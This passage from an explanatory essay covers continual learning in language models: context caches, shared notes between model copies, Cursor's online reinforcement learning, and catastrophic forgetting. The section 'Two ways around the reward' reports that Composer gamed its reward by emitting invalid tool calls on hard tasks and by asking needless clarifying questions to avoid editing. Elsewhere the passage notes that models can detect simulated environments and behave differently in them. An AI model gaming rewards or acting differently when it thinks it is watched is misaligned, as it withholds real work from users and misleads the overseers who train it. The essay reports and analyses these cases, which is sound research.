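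However, the 39-gigabyte figure for the cache is calculated, and DeepSeek built the model for contexts of up to a million tokens. Hazy Research mentions a 10-million-token context for Llama 4, which is still less than a quarter of what the three years would need. The calculation also assumes that the worker works with text. Video editing, the job that Patel and Amodei argued about, is one of the hardest to fit into a context. By Patel's estimate, an hour of video takes up about a million tokens, so an editor who watched four hours of footage a day would get through 44 million tokens in 11 days.

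### The 35-million-fold gap

The size of the cache is also the basis for Patel's calculation that Llama 3 70B stores about 35 million times as much for each token in its context as for each token of its training text. He first raised this difference in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with a former OpenAI researcher, as a possible reason why models seem so much more intelligent when they learn in context, but he wasn't sure it was relevant.

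The figure compares two amounts of storage, and storage is a poor measure of learning. The model computes the cache from the text and its own weights, so the software can delete the cache and rebuild it without losing anything. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one. A token's cache entry takes up 2.6 million bits, nearly all of which store the results of the model's processing. In *KV-LTM*, Kfir and Kfir (2026) calculate the difference for a personal assistant that handles 30,000 tokens a day. A year of its conversations takes up about 49 megabytes as text and, in most of the designs they consider, between 0.34 and 3.6 terabytes as cache.

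The newer models in the table show the same thing. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stores 368 times less per token than Llama 3 70B, but this does not mean that it learns 368 times less from what it reads. The figure for the weights is just as arbitrary, because training the same model on twice as much text would halve the number of bits per token, even though the model would probably be better.

Karpathy describes what a model learned in training as a "hazy recollection", like a book someone read a year ago, and the context as more like working memory. A model does give much better answers about a chapter of a book when the chapter is in its context, because the details are easier to get at. An accountant with the tax code open on the desk has the same advantage over one who studied it last year, but may still be the worse accountant.

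### Whether models learn from what they are given

Fitting three years of records into the context is useful only if the model learns from them, and the evidence on this supports Amodei less. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 contexts containing knowledge that models would rarely have seen in training, such as the laws of an invented country. The contexts average only 10,400 tokens, and the longest has 65,000. Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the 1,899 tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The models did worst, at 11.8%, on tasks such as working out a law from experimental data, which is closer to learning from experience than applying a written rule is. Many of the failures occurred because the models ignored something in the context.

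*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports limited gains from twelve methods for handling context better, compared with giving the model the full text. At 10,000 tokens, the text fit easily within the models' context windows, so a longer context would not have fixed these mistakes. GPT-5.1 is a year old, and today's models would surely score higher.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with almost the same name, tests more directly whether AI systems get better with experience. It contains sequences of problems in six fields, and each sequence has a hidden structure that the system can discover only by working through it. In one sequence, the system answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names, where some prices are in dollars and others in cents. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question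 and scores higher the fewer it uses, so remembering how the tables work helps. Halfway through, the database is reorganized, and part of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

A strong model could score well on such problems without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues run every system twice. In one run it keeps its history, and in the other it starts afresh on each problem. The gain is the difference as a share of the possible improvement:

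$$\text{gain} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{history}} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average score in each run and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible average. A system that scores 0.2 when it starts afresh and 0.4 with its history, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%.

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its history left in the context, achieved almost exactly that, with a gain of 25.4%. Its gain was 18.2% when it had to keep a notepad up to date instead, and the same change reduced GPT-5.4's gain from 20.1% to 7.8%. ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and cost more than three times as much to run as leaving the history in the context.

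Most of Asawa and colleagues' results support their conclusion that plain context beats dedicated memory systems, but there are exceptions. Mem0, which extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant, did as well as plain context with GPT-5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with a notepad than without one. The sequences are also short, at tens of problems each, which favors keeping everything in context. Asawa accepted this last point in a talk, *Beyond Static Intelligence* (2026).

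The gains were very uneven. Sonnet improved clearly at forecasting sales and tracking which radio channels were in use, but barely improved at poker, where it could have learned its opponents' habits, or on the epidemiology and codebase tasks. Asawa described one system that overestimated sales, guessed too low after being corrected, and returned to its original overestimate after a second correction, as if the first had been lost. Another system read useful notes in its own notepad but treated them as belonging to a different study.

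The benchmark shows that a model with frozen weights can learn from its own experience, as Amodei says, but the best system tested captured only a quarter of the available improvement. The models are from early 2026, and the benchmark doesn't test any method that changes the weights, so it can't show that such methods would do better.

### Notes that many copies can read

A longer context helps a fleet of copies much less than it helps a single copy. If 10,000 copies each take in 40,000 tokens a day, together they take in 400 million, or nine of the three-year histories every day. No copy could read all that. Copies also can't simply exchange their caches, because the stored values for a token depend on the text that came before it. Kfir and Kfir would have the model read each stored session separately and then combine the answers. A cache also works only with the weights that produced it,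 so Kfir and Kfir keep the original text as the permanent record. For copies with frozen weights to pool what they learn, something has to condense it into a short text that the others can read.

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay from early 2026, is the fullest defense of this view. Under its proposal, a copy writes two kinds of text when it finishes a task. Short memories, such as a client's preference for German, go into the context of every later copy. Longer documentation stays on disk for copies to open when they need it. In one example, the context holds a million tokens, half of them reserved for the task at hand. If the copy does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories about each, the other half fills up in 50 days. At 1,000 tokens a day in total, which the author finds more realistic, it takes well over a year.

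Writing good notes is difficult because a copy has to distinguish what it learned today from what is in its weights, which every copy has. The author thinks developers could train models to do this. A copy would do a task and write notes, fresh copies would use those notes to attempt similar and unrelated tasks, and the reward would depend on all the copies' results, minus a penalty for the length of the notes. Including unrelated tasks would teach the model when to ignore a note. The author had not tried this.

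Spark, the system Tablan and colleagues used in their July 2026 study, shows how sharing can work in practice. Its makers, who ran the study, sell it as a common memory for many agents. After a conversation ends, the agent writes one rule for what to do and when. It files the rule under a question that a later agent might ask, such as how to book this contractor's invoices. Software rejects malicious or worthless notes, and if the lesson is already stored, it adds the new note to the old one as supporting evidence. Later agents search the store and rate what they find, and good ratings move a note up in the search results. A rare lesson is kept in full because only one copy has to write it down for any other copy to find it, whereas averaging the weight changes of 10,000 copies would have almost erased it.

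Tablan and colleagues tested Spark on 97 customer service tasks at a simulated bank. The agent talks to a customer played by another model, searches about 700 policy documents for the rules, and succeeds if the bank's database ends up in the right state. Each agent went through all the tasks four times under one of three conditions. In the baseline, it kept no notes. In the "experience" condition, it learned after each conversation only whether it had succeeded, and wrote its own lesson. In the "instruction" condition, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. A further experiment gave each of the two models the finished notes that the other had written under instruction. These were the average success rates:

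| Notes available | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Its own, from experience | 10.3% | not run |
| Its own, from instruction | 17.0% | 39.7% |
| The other model's, from instruction | 28.9% | 31.4% |

Notes helped in every case, and corrections helped much more than verdicts. Mistral never solved 84 of the tasks without notes. It solved 22 of those at least once with notes from corrections, but only 5 with notes from verdicts. However, it was less reliable on what it had learned from corrections. When it solved a task in one round, it had a 65% chance of solving it again in the next, compared with 88% for lessons from experience. This may be because corrections let it attempt harder tasks. Sonnet, with corrections, had an 83% chance.

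The note-exchange results are the best evidence here that models can pool what they learn without any change to their weights. With Sonnet's notes, Mistral succeeded more than four times as often as it did alone, and more often than Sonnet did without notes. Part of this gain came from a head start, since Sonnet's notes were complete when Mistral began, whereas Mistral's own store had started empty. But even in its fourth round, with three rounds of its own notes, Mistral solved only 24% of the tasks. Sonnet also gained from Mistral's notes, even though Mistral is a much weaker model, because Mistral had learned some lessons that Sonnet lacked.

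The study's main weakness is that the agents kept meeting the same 97 tasks. The customers' wording varied, but a note from the first round often contained the correction for the same problem in the second. By the end of the first round, the store already held lessons from most of the other tasks, but first attempts went about as well as they did without notes. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task depends on its own rule. That may be right, but it means their evidence applies to recurring problems and hardly at all to new ones. Their feedback was also always correct, whereas a shared store of real-world corrections would spread wrong or harmful lessons too.

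Pooling notes would still be valuable. Much office work consists of problems that another copy has already faced, such as the retention rule. If many firms agreed to share such rules, a common store could deliver them within minutes.

### What notes leave out

Some of what a copy learns gets lost when it writes a note. Kfir and Kfir cite an older test in which GPT-4o answered about 92% of questions correctly when it read a user's whole chat history, while ChatGPT, running the same model with its own memory feature, managed about 58%. ChatGPT often recorded the right fact and then changed it while compressing its notes. Because the test compared whole products, it can't show how much of the difference came from the notes. However, the makers of Zep, a memory system that retrieves selected facts, report that it beat a model reading full histories of about 115,000 tokens. Retrieval can help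 by leaving out what doesn't matter, but the copy that writes a note has to guess what will matter later, and nobody can retrieve a detail it left out unless the original text is still there.

Patel also argues that notes wouldn't be enough even if they lost no details, because his saxophone students could have perfect notes and still not be able to play. Readers who commented on *Prosaic Continual Learning* made a similar argument about chess. One wrote that a model can learn the rules of a new game from its context but can't become as good as the best human players by reading about as many games as they did. This reader thought today's models mostly use long contexts to look things up with skills they already have, much as they would search the web. Another said that experts differ from beginners because their knowledge has become part of how they think, and they don't have to consult it.

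The essay's author had two answers. The first was that a copy that writes down its mistakes, and the reasons for them, gives the next copy a better start, so a series of copies could keep improving at the game. The second was that people may need to build knowledge into their brains only because they can keep so little in mind at once, around ten things by the author's estimate. A model that can hold a million tokens might not need to. This second answer is speculative, and the models in Dou and colleagues' tests overlooked things in contexts of 10,000 tokens, which is evidence against it, though better models may well fix that. The first answer is easier to test, and results so far are mixed. Notes clearly helped the bank's agents with rules, but Sonnet hardly improved at poker even with its whole history in context. None of these experiments followed a copy for months, which is how long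 Patel's editors take to get good.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* concedes that notes don't make a model more intelligent. It relies on the next version for gains in intelligence, and that version would inherit the notes and documentation and start by tidying them up. It adds that if new versions came out every day or every hour, instead of every 50 days or so, the result would be practically the same as continual learning.

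## The view that weights already learn from use, in batches

The company behind the code editor Cursor has come close to the hourly model releases imagined in *Prosaic Continual Learning*. It has retrained two of its models on their users' reactions and released updated versions several times a day. If that counts as continual learning, the obstacle Patel describes is already partly gone, because a deployed model's weights change with use, in batches, and every copy gets the changes.

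### The Tab model

Cursor started with Tab, a model that predicts what a programmer will do next and suggests it. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, the model runs at every keystroke and handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a lot of data about which suggestions people want. In 2025, Tab made too many bad suggestions, which break a programmer's concentration. Cursor chose to change Tab itself through reinforcement learning rather than add a second model to filter out the bad suggestions.

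In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making the suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so a suggestion is worth making only if the programmer has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. (The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion, among other things.) The training then follows the policy gradient, a standard formula for the direction in which to move the weights:

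$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\; a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(s,a)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \right]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $s$ is the state of the programmer's code, $a$ is the model's action, $R$ is the reward for that action, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. The update makes rewarded actions more likely and punished ones less likely.

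The average has to be over the current model's actions, so the data must be on-policy. Once an update changes the weights, the suggestions already collected come from a slightly different model. Cursor therefore has to deploy the new version and see how users react before the next update. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$) and rejected fewer. Tab had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion. Every user got this improvement, but it is far less than learning a job.

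### A new Composer every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does much more than Tab. It reads files, runs commands and edits code on a user's instructions. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor had extended the method to it:

1. Users work with the current checkpoint, and the editor records how they respond, over billions of tokens.
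2. Software turns those responses into rewards.
3. The training system works out how to adjust all of the model's weights and makes the changes.
4. The new checkpoint goes through a set of tests, including CursorBench, which consists of tasks from the company's own engineers' sessions. This is to catch any ability that has become noticeably worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint, and the next round begins.

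The cycle takes about five hours, which is short enough to keep the data on-policy, or nearly so. The short cycle also meets Hinton's condition for exact averaging, since the copies that produce a batch all have the same weights. Hinton's other condition was that each text contain the right answer. Here the user's reaction replaces the right answer and is also used to select what to learn, so nobody has to read the sessions.

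Cursor does this because users are hard to simulate. It trained Composer 2, a later version, mainly in simulated Cursor sessions, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). But these sessions reproduce the computer much better than the person giving the instructions. Another reason, which Federico Cassano of Cursor gave in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, is that a model can sometimes detect that an environment is fake and then behaves differently than it does with real users.

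In simulation, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the training compares the attempts. In real use, a user normally makes a request once and sees one attempt, so the reward reflects the difficulty of the task and the user's mood as well as the quality of the work. Jackson and colleagues report that the signal is noisy and that they need large batches to make any progress.

New weights can be delivered by sending only what changed. Composer 2 has about a trillion weights, but each training step changes them so little that the differences compress to a few gigabytes. During training, Cursor sent these differences to computing clusters in the United States and Europe, which used them to rebuild the full model.

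### What the improvement amounts to

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test that gave some users the new version and others the old one. The new version's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

These measurements come from real work, so they are better evidence than a benchmark score that a deployed model can improve from use. But the gains are small. If users had been keeping 80% of edits (a made-up figure), reliably detecting a 2.28% rise would take about 7,000 edits from each version. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many rounds of training produced these gains, so it isn't clear whether they keep adding up. By comparison, CursorBench scores rose from 44.2% for Composer 1.5 to 61.3% for Composer 2, after Cursor switched to a stronger base model, trained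 it further on code and put it through simulated reinforcement learning. The two sets of numbers measure different things, but most of Composer's progress probably came from ordinary retraining.

The three measures also don't cover everything that matters. An edit can survive because it is good or because nobody has found the bug yet. A user who gives up sends no dissatisfied message. More of a model's edits will survive if it attempts only easy ones, and something similar happened in training.

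### Two ways around the reward

Composer can act in a user's project only through tool calls, which are commands in a fixed format, such as one to read a file. Cursor's training system originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer then began to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never receive a negative reward. The update formula suggests how this can happen. On hard tasks, valid attempts often failed, so training made them less likely, while invalid calls went unpenalized and their share grew. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

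In the second case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. So it learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking too many questions score worse than editing, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the fall in its monitoring and changed the reward. Tab's reward has much the same structure, with 0 for doing nothing, and there it produced the restraint that Cursor wanted. When people ask an agent to write code, the same incentive leads it to avoid writing it.

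Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use gives a model more to exploit, since every part of the system that collects and scores the data can have a flaw. But they think such exploits are more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users trying to finish their work will object, and each exploit "essentially becomes a bug report". This argument is persuasive for failures that users notice, but less so for the clarifying questions, which can look like diligence to any one user. Cursor found that problem by watching a total across all users.

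### The slower route

Developers more often save records of use and train the next release partly on them. One large example is Grok 4.5, a general-purpose model that Cursor trained jointly with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported its launch on July 8. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, much of it showing how developers work with agents and how agents use software tools.

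Training on transcripts can teach a model things that a reward can't, because a reward only records how well something went, while a transcript also contains what the user said. A user's correction, for example, can become training text. Material can also enter the training data by accident. An old snapshot of Cursor's codebase ended up in Grok 4.5's training data and gave the model an unfair advantage of unknown size on CursorBench.

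The drawback is that a lesson from the week after the records close has to wait for the next release, which may be months away. New releases also raise a problem for the faster route, live updates. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* explains that Grok 4.7 uses a new, larger base model than Grok 4.6. When a developer changes the base model, it can't carry over whatever live updates did to the old weights. It has to train the new model on the old records again or have the old model produce examples for the new one. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes the second method, in which Grok 4.5 regenerated the worked examples that its successor learned from. Over several generations, the lessons survive in the data more than in any set of weights.

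### Where things stood in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have confirmed that it updates the shared weights of a general-purpose model from live use between releases. Cursor's announcements of Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 describe training that finished before release. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reported in November that Grok 4.8 had finished pretraining and would go through reinforcement learning before reaching a limited group of users.

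The closest candidate is an earlier model, Grok 4.20, released as a public beta in February 2026. AIgazine described a weekly cycle in which the developer deploys the model, collects feedback, learns from it and validates the result with A/B tests. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a vendor's blog post, called this a "Rapid Learning Architecture" that updates the model's capabilities from real use every week. Neither source is strong, and neither establishes that the weights changed, because a developer can also improve a product every week by rewriting its standing instructions or fixing its tools. If the weekly updates did include retraining on users' feedback, Grok 4.20 did what Cursor does, but more slowly and with a general-purpose model.

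It isn't clear whether Cursor's five-hour cycle is still running. In July the company said it would keep offering Composer 2.5 and release more models of that size. SpaceX has since completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. On November 30, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product is now called Grok Build.

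Douglas forecast a satisfying solution in 2026 on the No Priors podcast, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026). Composer's weights learned from use within hours, but this doesn't seem to be the solution he had in mind. Cursor was already training Tab in this way in 2025, and if that had been enough, there would have been nothing left to solve in 2026. Composer did make progress by extending the method to a much more capable model.

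Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, described a stricter standard to Transformer. He said a system that learns as people do would collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and take in new information without overwriting the old. Composer's cycle collects data automatically, but Cursor's engineers decided what counts as success and had to correct that decision at least twice. By Liu's standard, the forecast will have failed unless something changes in the last weeks of the year.

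### One objective for everyone

Patel replies that systems like these learn the same thing from all their users, while he wants a model that learns each user's job.

Suppose a bookkeeping model went through Composer's cycle with the contractor's invoice. A copy enters the full $20,000 as due in 30 days, and the bookkeeper objects. The reward for that entry is negative, so the update makes it slightly less likely. The update doesn't directly make the right entry, $19,000 now and $1,000 held back, more likely, because the copy hadn't produced it. With the correction in its context, the copy produces the right entry and earns a positive reward, but this mostly reinforces following a correction, which the model could already do. Meanwhile, in the same batch, thousands of firms whose customers hold nothing back are rewarding the entry this bookkeeper rejected. As a result, the update adds almost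 nothing about the 5% rule to the weights.

The model could still learn a more general lesson. Some copies will happen to check a builder's contract for retentions before booking an invoice, and their users will have fewer complaints. If this happens at enough firms, the model will learn to check. Patel's reply is therefore right about rare cases and facts specific to one firm. It is weaker against shared habits, such as looking things up before acting or knowing when to ask, which are a large part of being good at a job. A single objective can teach many such habits. A model with these habits could then read the firm's particular rules from its notes, much as Amodei proposes.

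Jackson and colleagues are looking at ways to tailor Composer to particular organizations or types of work. Training on one organization's sessions would remove the influence of everyone else's, but the noise would be harder to overcome, because few organizations produce billions of tokens between checkpoints. The model would still learn on the job, but its lessons would not be shared across organizations.

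Slow feedback is a further limit. Composer usually gets feedback from its user within an hour of an edit. Cursor expects agents to work for hours at a time and to get less frequent but clearer feedback, given on each finished piece of work, and it is adapting the cycle for this. The contractor's retentions take much longer. If the inspection comes after eight months, a model with a new checkpoint every five hours will have gone through more than 1,100 versions by then, and the data will be far from on-policy. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on such data is harder and more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps.

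### The case that weight-based learning is close

Some people think that learning in the weights is nearer than this suggests. Cursor has shown that a company can already turn users' reactions into new weights for one of the larger models in use. Developers would still need a better way for models to learn from each session, and researchers have several candidates. Andrej Karpathy told an interviewer that the field might be only "three or four or five" big papers away, Transformer reported. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting, the main reason developers are afraid to update a model on a few examples, is "totally curable".

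Two designs from Google Research attracted the most attention. Titans, from December 2024, attaches a small memory network to a larger model. The larger model's weights stay fixed, while the memory network updates its own during use whenever the input is surprising. Nested Learning, from November 2025, divides a model into layers that change at different speeds. The fast layers adapt immediately to new information, while the slow ones change little, which helps preserve what the model already knows. Hope, a model built on this principle, beat standard designs of similar size on several benchmarks.

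But Hope has at most 1.3 billion weights, and the benchmarks didn't test whether it could learn new skills in a real setting. Liu told Transformer that the idea was not new and was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". When asked how far the work had brought the field toward continual learning, Ali Behrouz, the lead author of the Nested Learning paper, said it might be enough but he doubted it. The approach could still succeed quickly, since Composer's method went from a small autocomplete model to a large agent within about a year.

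Even if designs like these succeed, much of Patel's argument would remain unproved. Titans and Hope let one running model learn from its own stream of experience. If every copy did this, their weights would drift apart and would still have to be combined. Cursor avoids that problem by keeping all copies identical while it gathers data, but then no copy learns anything until the next checkpoint, which mainly reflects what many users had in common. Neither Cursor nor Google has shown a system in which one copy can learn from a single bookkeeper's correction, keep it intact and pass it to every other copy through the weights.

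## Whether training on new experience destroys old abilities

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of old abilities when a model is trained on something new, and it makes developers wary of training on one bookkeeper's correction. It can happen even in a model with only two weights.

### Forgetting in a model with two weights

Suppose a model takes in two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ both start at 0. In task A, the input is (1, 1) and the right output is 1, so any two weights that add up to 1 will work. Because the two inputs are equal, gradient descent raises both weights equally and stops at (0.5, 0.5).

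In task B, the input is (1, 0) and the right output is again 1, but the model outputs 0.5. The second input is 0, so only the first weight affects the output, and training raises that weight until the weights are (1, 0.5). The model now gets B right, but its output on A has risen from 1 to 1.5. Task A was no longer part of the loss, so the loss did not penalize this error.

The weights (1, 0) give the right output on both tasks, and training on A and B together finds them. The model therefore had enough capacity for both, and it forgot A because of the order in which it was trained on the examples.

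This is why replay works, where replay means mixing earlier examples, or similar ones, into the new training. Suppose the weights are (1, 0.5) and the model trains on A again until it gets A right. Both weights fall by 0.25, to (0.75, 0.25). Training on B again then raises the first weight back to 1, which leaves an error on A of 0.25 instead of 0.5. Each further round of A and then B halves that error again, so the weights approach (1, 0).

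How much one lesson disturbs another depends on how far their inputs overlap. If $e_B$ is the amount by which the output on B falls short, one training step on B changes the output on A by

$$\eta \, e_B \, (x_A \cdot x_B)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $x_A \cdot x_B$ is the dot product, which multiplies the two inputs position by position and adds the results. For A and B it is $1 \times 1 + 1 \times 0 = 1$. Now take a task C with the input (1, −1). Its dot product with A is $1 - 1 = 0$. Training on C raises one weight by exactly as much as it lowers the other, so their sum stays at 1 and A is safe, whatever the right output for C is. In this sense, tasks with unrelated inputs don't interfere.

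Nearly identical tasks don't interfere much either, since a model that has learned one already does well on the other. Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues report in *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* that forgetting in neural networks tends to be worst when two tasks are moderately similar. This is a problem for office work, where a contractor's invoice and a bakery's invoice are alike in most ways but need different entries.

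*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the arithmetic experiment with which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen brought the problem to researchers' attention in 1989. They trained a small network on the 17 sums that add 1 to a single digit until it got all of them right, then trained it on the 17 sums that add 2. Its accuracy on the old sums fell to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten rounds, and to zero after 15. People also forget old material when they learn something similar, but they forgot it fairly gradually in the experiments that French compares with this one.

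McCloskey and Cohen traced the problem to the single set of weights that all the sums shared. That sharing also lets a network apply what it has learned to new cases, so giving every fact its own weights would make the network much less useful.

### Protecting the weights that matter

Replay has a cost that grows with experience. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, point out that the number of stored examples has to grow in proportion to the number of tasks. They proposed a method that needs no old examples, called elastic weight consolidation. It works out how much the old task depends on each weight and then makes the important weights harder to move. While the network learns task B, it minimizes

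$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i}\right)^2$$

Here $L_B$ is the loss on B, $\theta^*_{A,i}$ is the value of weight $i$ after training on A, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the protection. $F_i$ estimates how sensitive task A is to weight $i$. Each term acts like a spring that pulls a weight back toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to A.

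In the two-weight model, A is equally sensitive to both weights. With $F_1 = F_2 = 1$, a strength of 1 and half the squared error as the loss, the model has to minimize

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - 0.5)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_2 - 0.5)^2$$

The first weight settles at 0.75, halfway between 0.5 and 1, and nothing moves the second from 0.5. The output is then 1.25 on A and 0.75 on B, so each task is off by 0.25. Raising the strength $\lambda$ reduces the error on A but increases the error on B, and in this example the two errors always add up to 0.5.

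The springs don't lead the model to the solution that fits both tasks because each spring acts on a single weight. Task A only requires the weights to sum to 1, so the first weight could rise without harming performance if the second fell by the same amount. The full version of $F$, a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights, contains this information and would lead the model to (1, 0). But for a model with a billion weights, that matrix would have a billion billion entries, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues keep only its diagonal, which has one entry per weight.

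Forgetting is easier to avoid in a large network than in this example. The network has many more weights than a task needs, so some solution to B is probably close to the old solution to A. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this on ten Atari games that the network played in turn. They capped the score for each game at 1, the human level, for a maximum of 10. With ordinary training, the network never learned to play more than one game at a time, and its total stayed below 1. With the springs it learned several, though replay within each game and a few weights reserved for each game also helped somewhat. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed on image tasks that the method greatly reduces forgetting but makes new learning slightly less efficient.

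### Losing the ability to learn

Even if a network forgets nothing, it may become worse at learning new things after a lot of training. This is called loss of plasticity. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) trained a network on 2,000 tasks in a row, each of which involved telling two kinds of object apart in photographs. For each task, they trained it on 1,200 images and tested it on 200 others. They didn't retest it on earlier tasks, so forgetting them couldn't lower its score, but its accuracy still fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about the same as a much simpler linear network.

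Sutton co-wrote that work, and its remedy, continual backpropagation, is half of the cure that he and Javed propose. A network starts out with random weights, which give training many different units to build on, but training gradually reduces this variety. Continual backpropagation keeps a running score for every unit. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) explains that the original score multiplies how strongly the unit responds by the total size of its outgoing weights. The algorithm occasionally gives the lowest-scoring unit fresh random weights, usually with several updates between replacements. In Dohare and colleagues' experiments, this seemed to preserve plasticity indefinitely. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, the later version of the work, Dohare, Hernandez Garcia and colleagues conclude that gradient descent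 alone isn't enough and that lasting learning needs a random component.

None of this shows that forgetting is "totally curable", as Sutton told Sequoia Capital. Dohare and colleagues say they study a different problem. Sutton proposes to cure forgetting with the other half of his plan, the learned step sizes. Step sizes alone aren't enough in the two-weight model. Because the second input in B is 0, training on B never changes the second weight, however large its step size. A smaller step for the first weight would slow the forgetting of A, but it would slow the learning of B just as much. A fresh unit that responded only to B would solve the problem, which may be why Sutton wants both parts together. He has not yet shown that they work, but hopes to in the next couple of years.

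Replacing units could cause some forgetting. Each unit's score is a running average, so a unit needed only to handle a contractor's retention, which appears once in thousands of invoices, might look unused.

Language models lose plasticity too, but slowly. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models of 5 million to 314 million weights (not counting those that encode the vocabulary) on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each at a time. After every cycle they copied the model, trained the copy on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and threw the copy away. At first, practice in other languages helped with Vietnamese. The help was over 1.5% for the largest model, as measured by the loss during learning. Eventually every model began to get worse at learning it. The turning point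 came later in larger models, and fitted the curve

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \, P^{0.8269}$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. A model ten times as large can therefore train for about 6.7 times as long before its ability to learn declines. For a model with a billion weights, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This agrees roughly with an earlier study in which models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion.

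For a model the size of Llama 3 70B, the same formula gives about 60 trillion tokens, four times as many as Meta trained it on. That is a very long extrapolation from models less than 1/200 of the size. But if it is anywhere near right, a developer that retrains a large model on its users' sessions has a lot of time before it runs into the problem, and can start again from a new base model before then.

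### What size and pretraining change

The early experiments used small networks with no other training. In May 2026 the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen argued in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that this misled the field, and that scale and pretraining have since greatly reduced interference but not eliminated it.

Lampinen's most direct evidence is that developers already train each language model in several very different stages. If each stage destroyed what the previous one had taught, the products wouldn't work. He also cites studies of image models in which wider networks forgot less, partly because the gradients for different tasks were sparser and closer to orthogonal (their dot product was closer to 0). Tasks B and C in the two-weight model differ in this way. Other studies he cites found that pretrained models forget less than models trained from scratch, and that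 the advantage grows with model size. French described an early version of this result, in which a network first trained on random samples from a subject with regular patterns. Later lessons in that subject then stopped causing interference because they resembled what the network had already learned.

Lampinen and his colleagues think that this is also why larger language models learn more. A large model retains a rare pattern until it next appears, by which time a small model has overwritten it. If they are right, size would especially help a model remember the retention rule, which few sessions mention.

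Some forgetting may also be shallower than it looks. Lampinen describes several studies in which a network failed at an old task but its inner layers still contained the necessary information, and retraining the last layer restored the skill fairly easily. *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (Hess, Verwimp and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a matter of debate. For language models, *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites an earlier study that similarly concluded that fine-tuning distorts how the model identifies the task but leaves its abilities in place.

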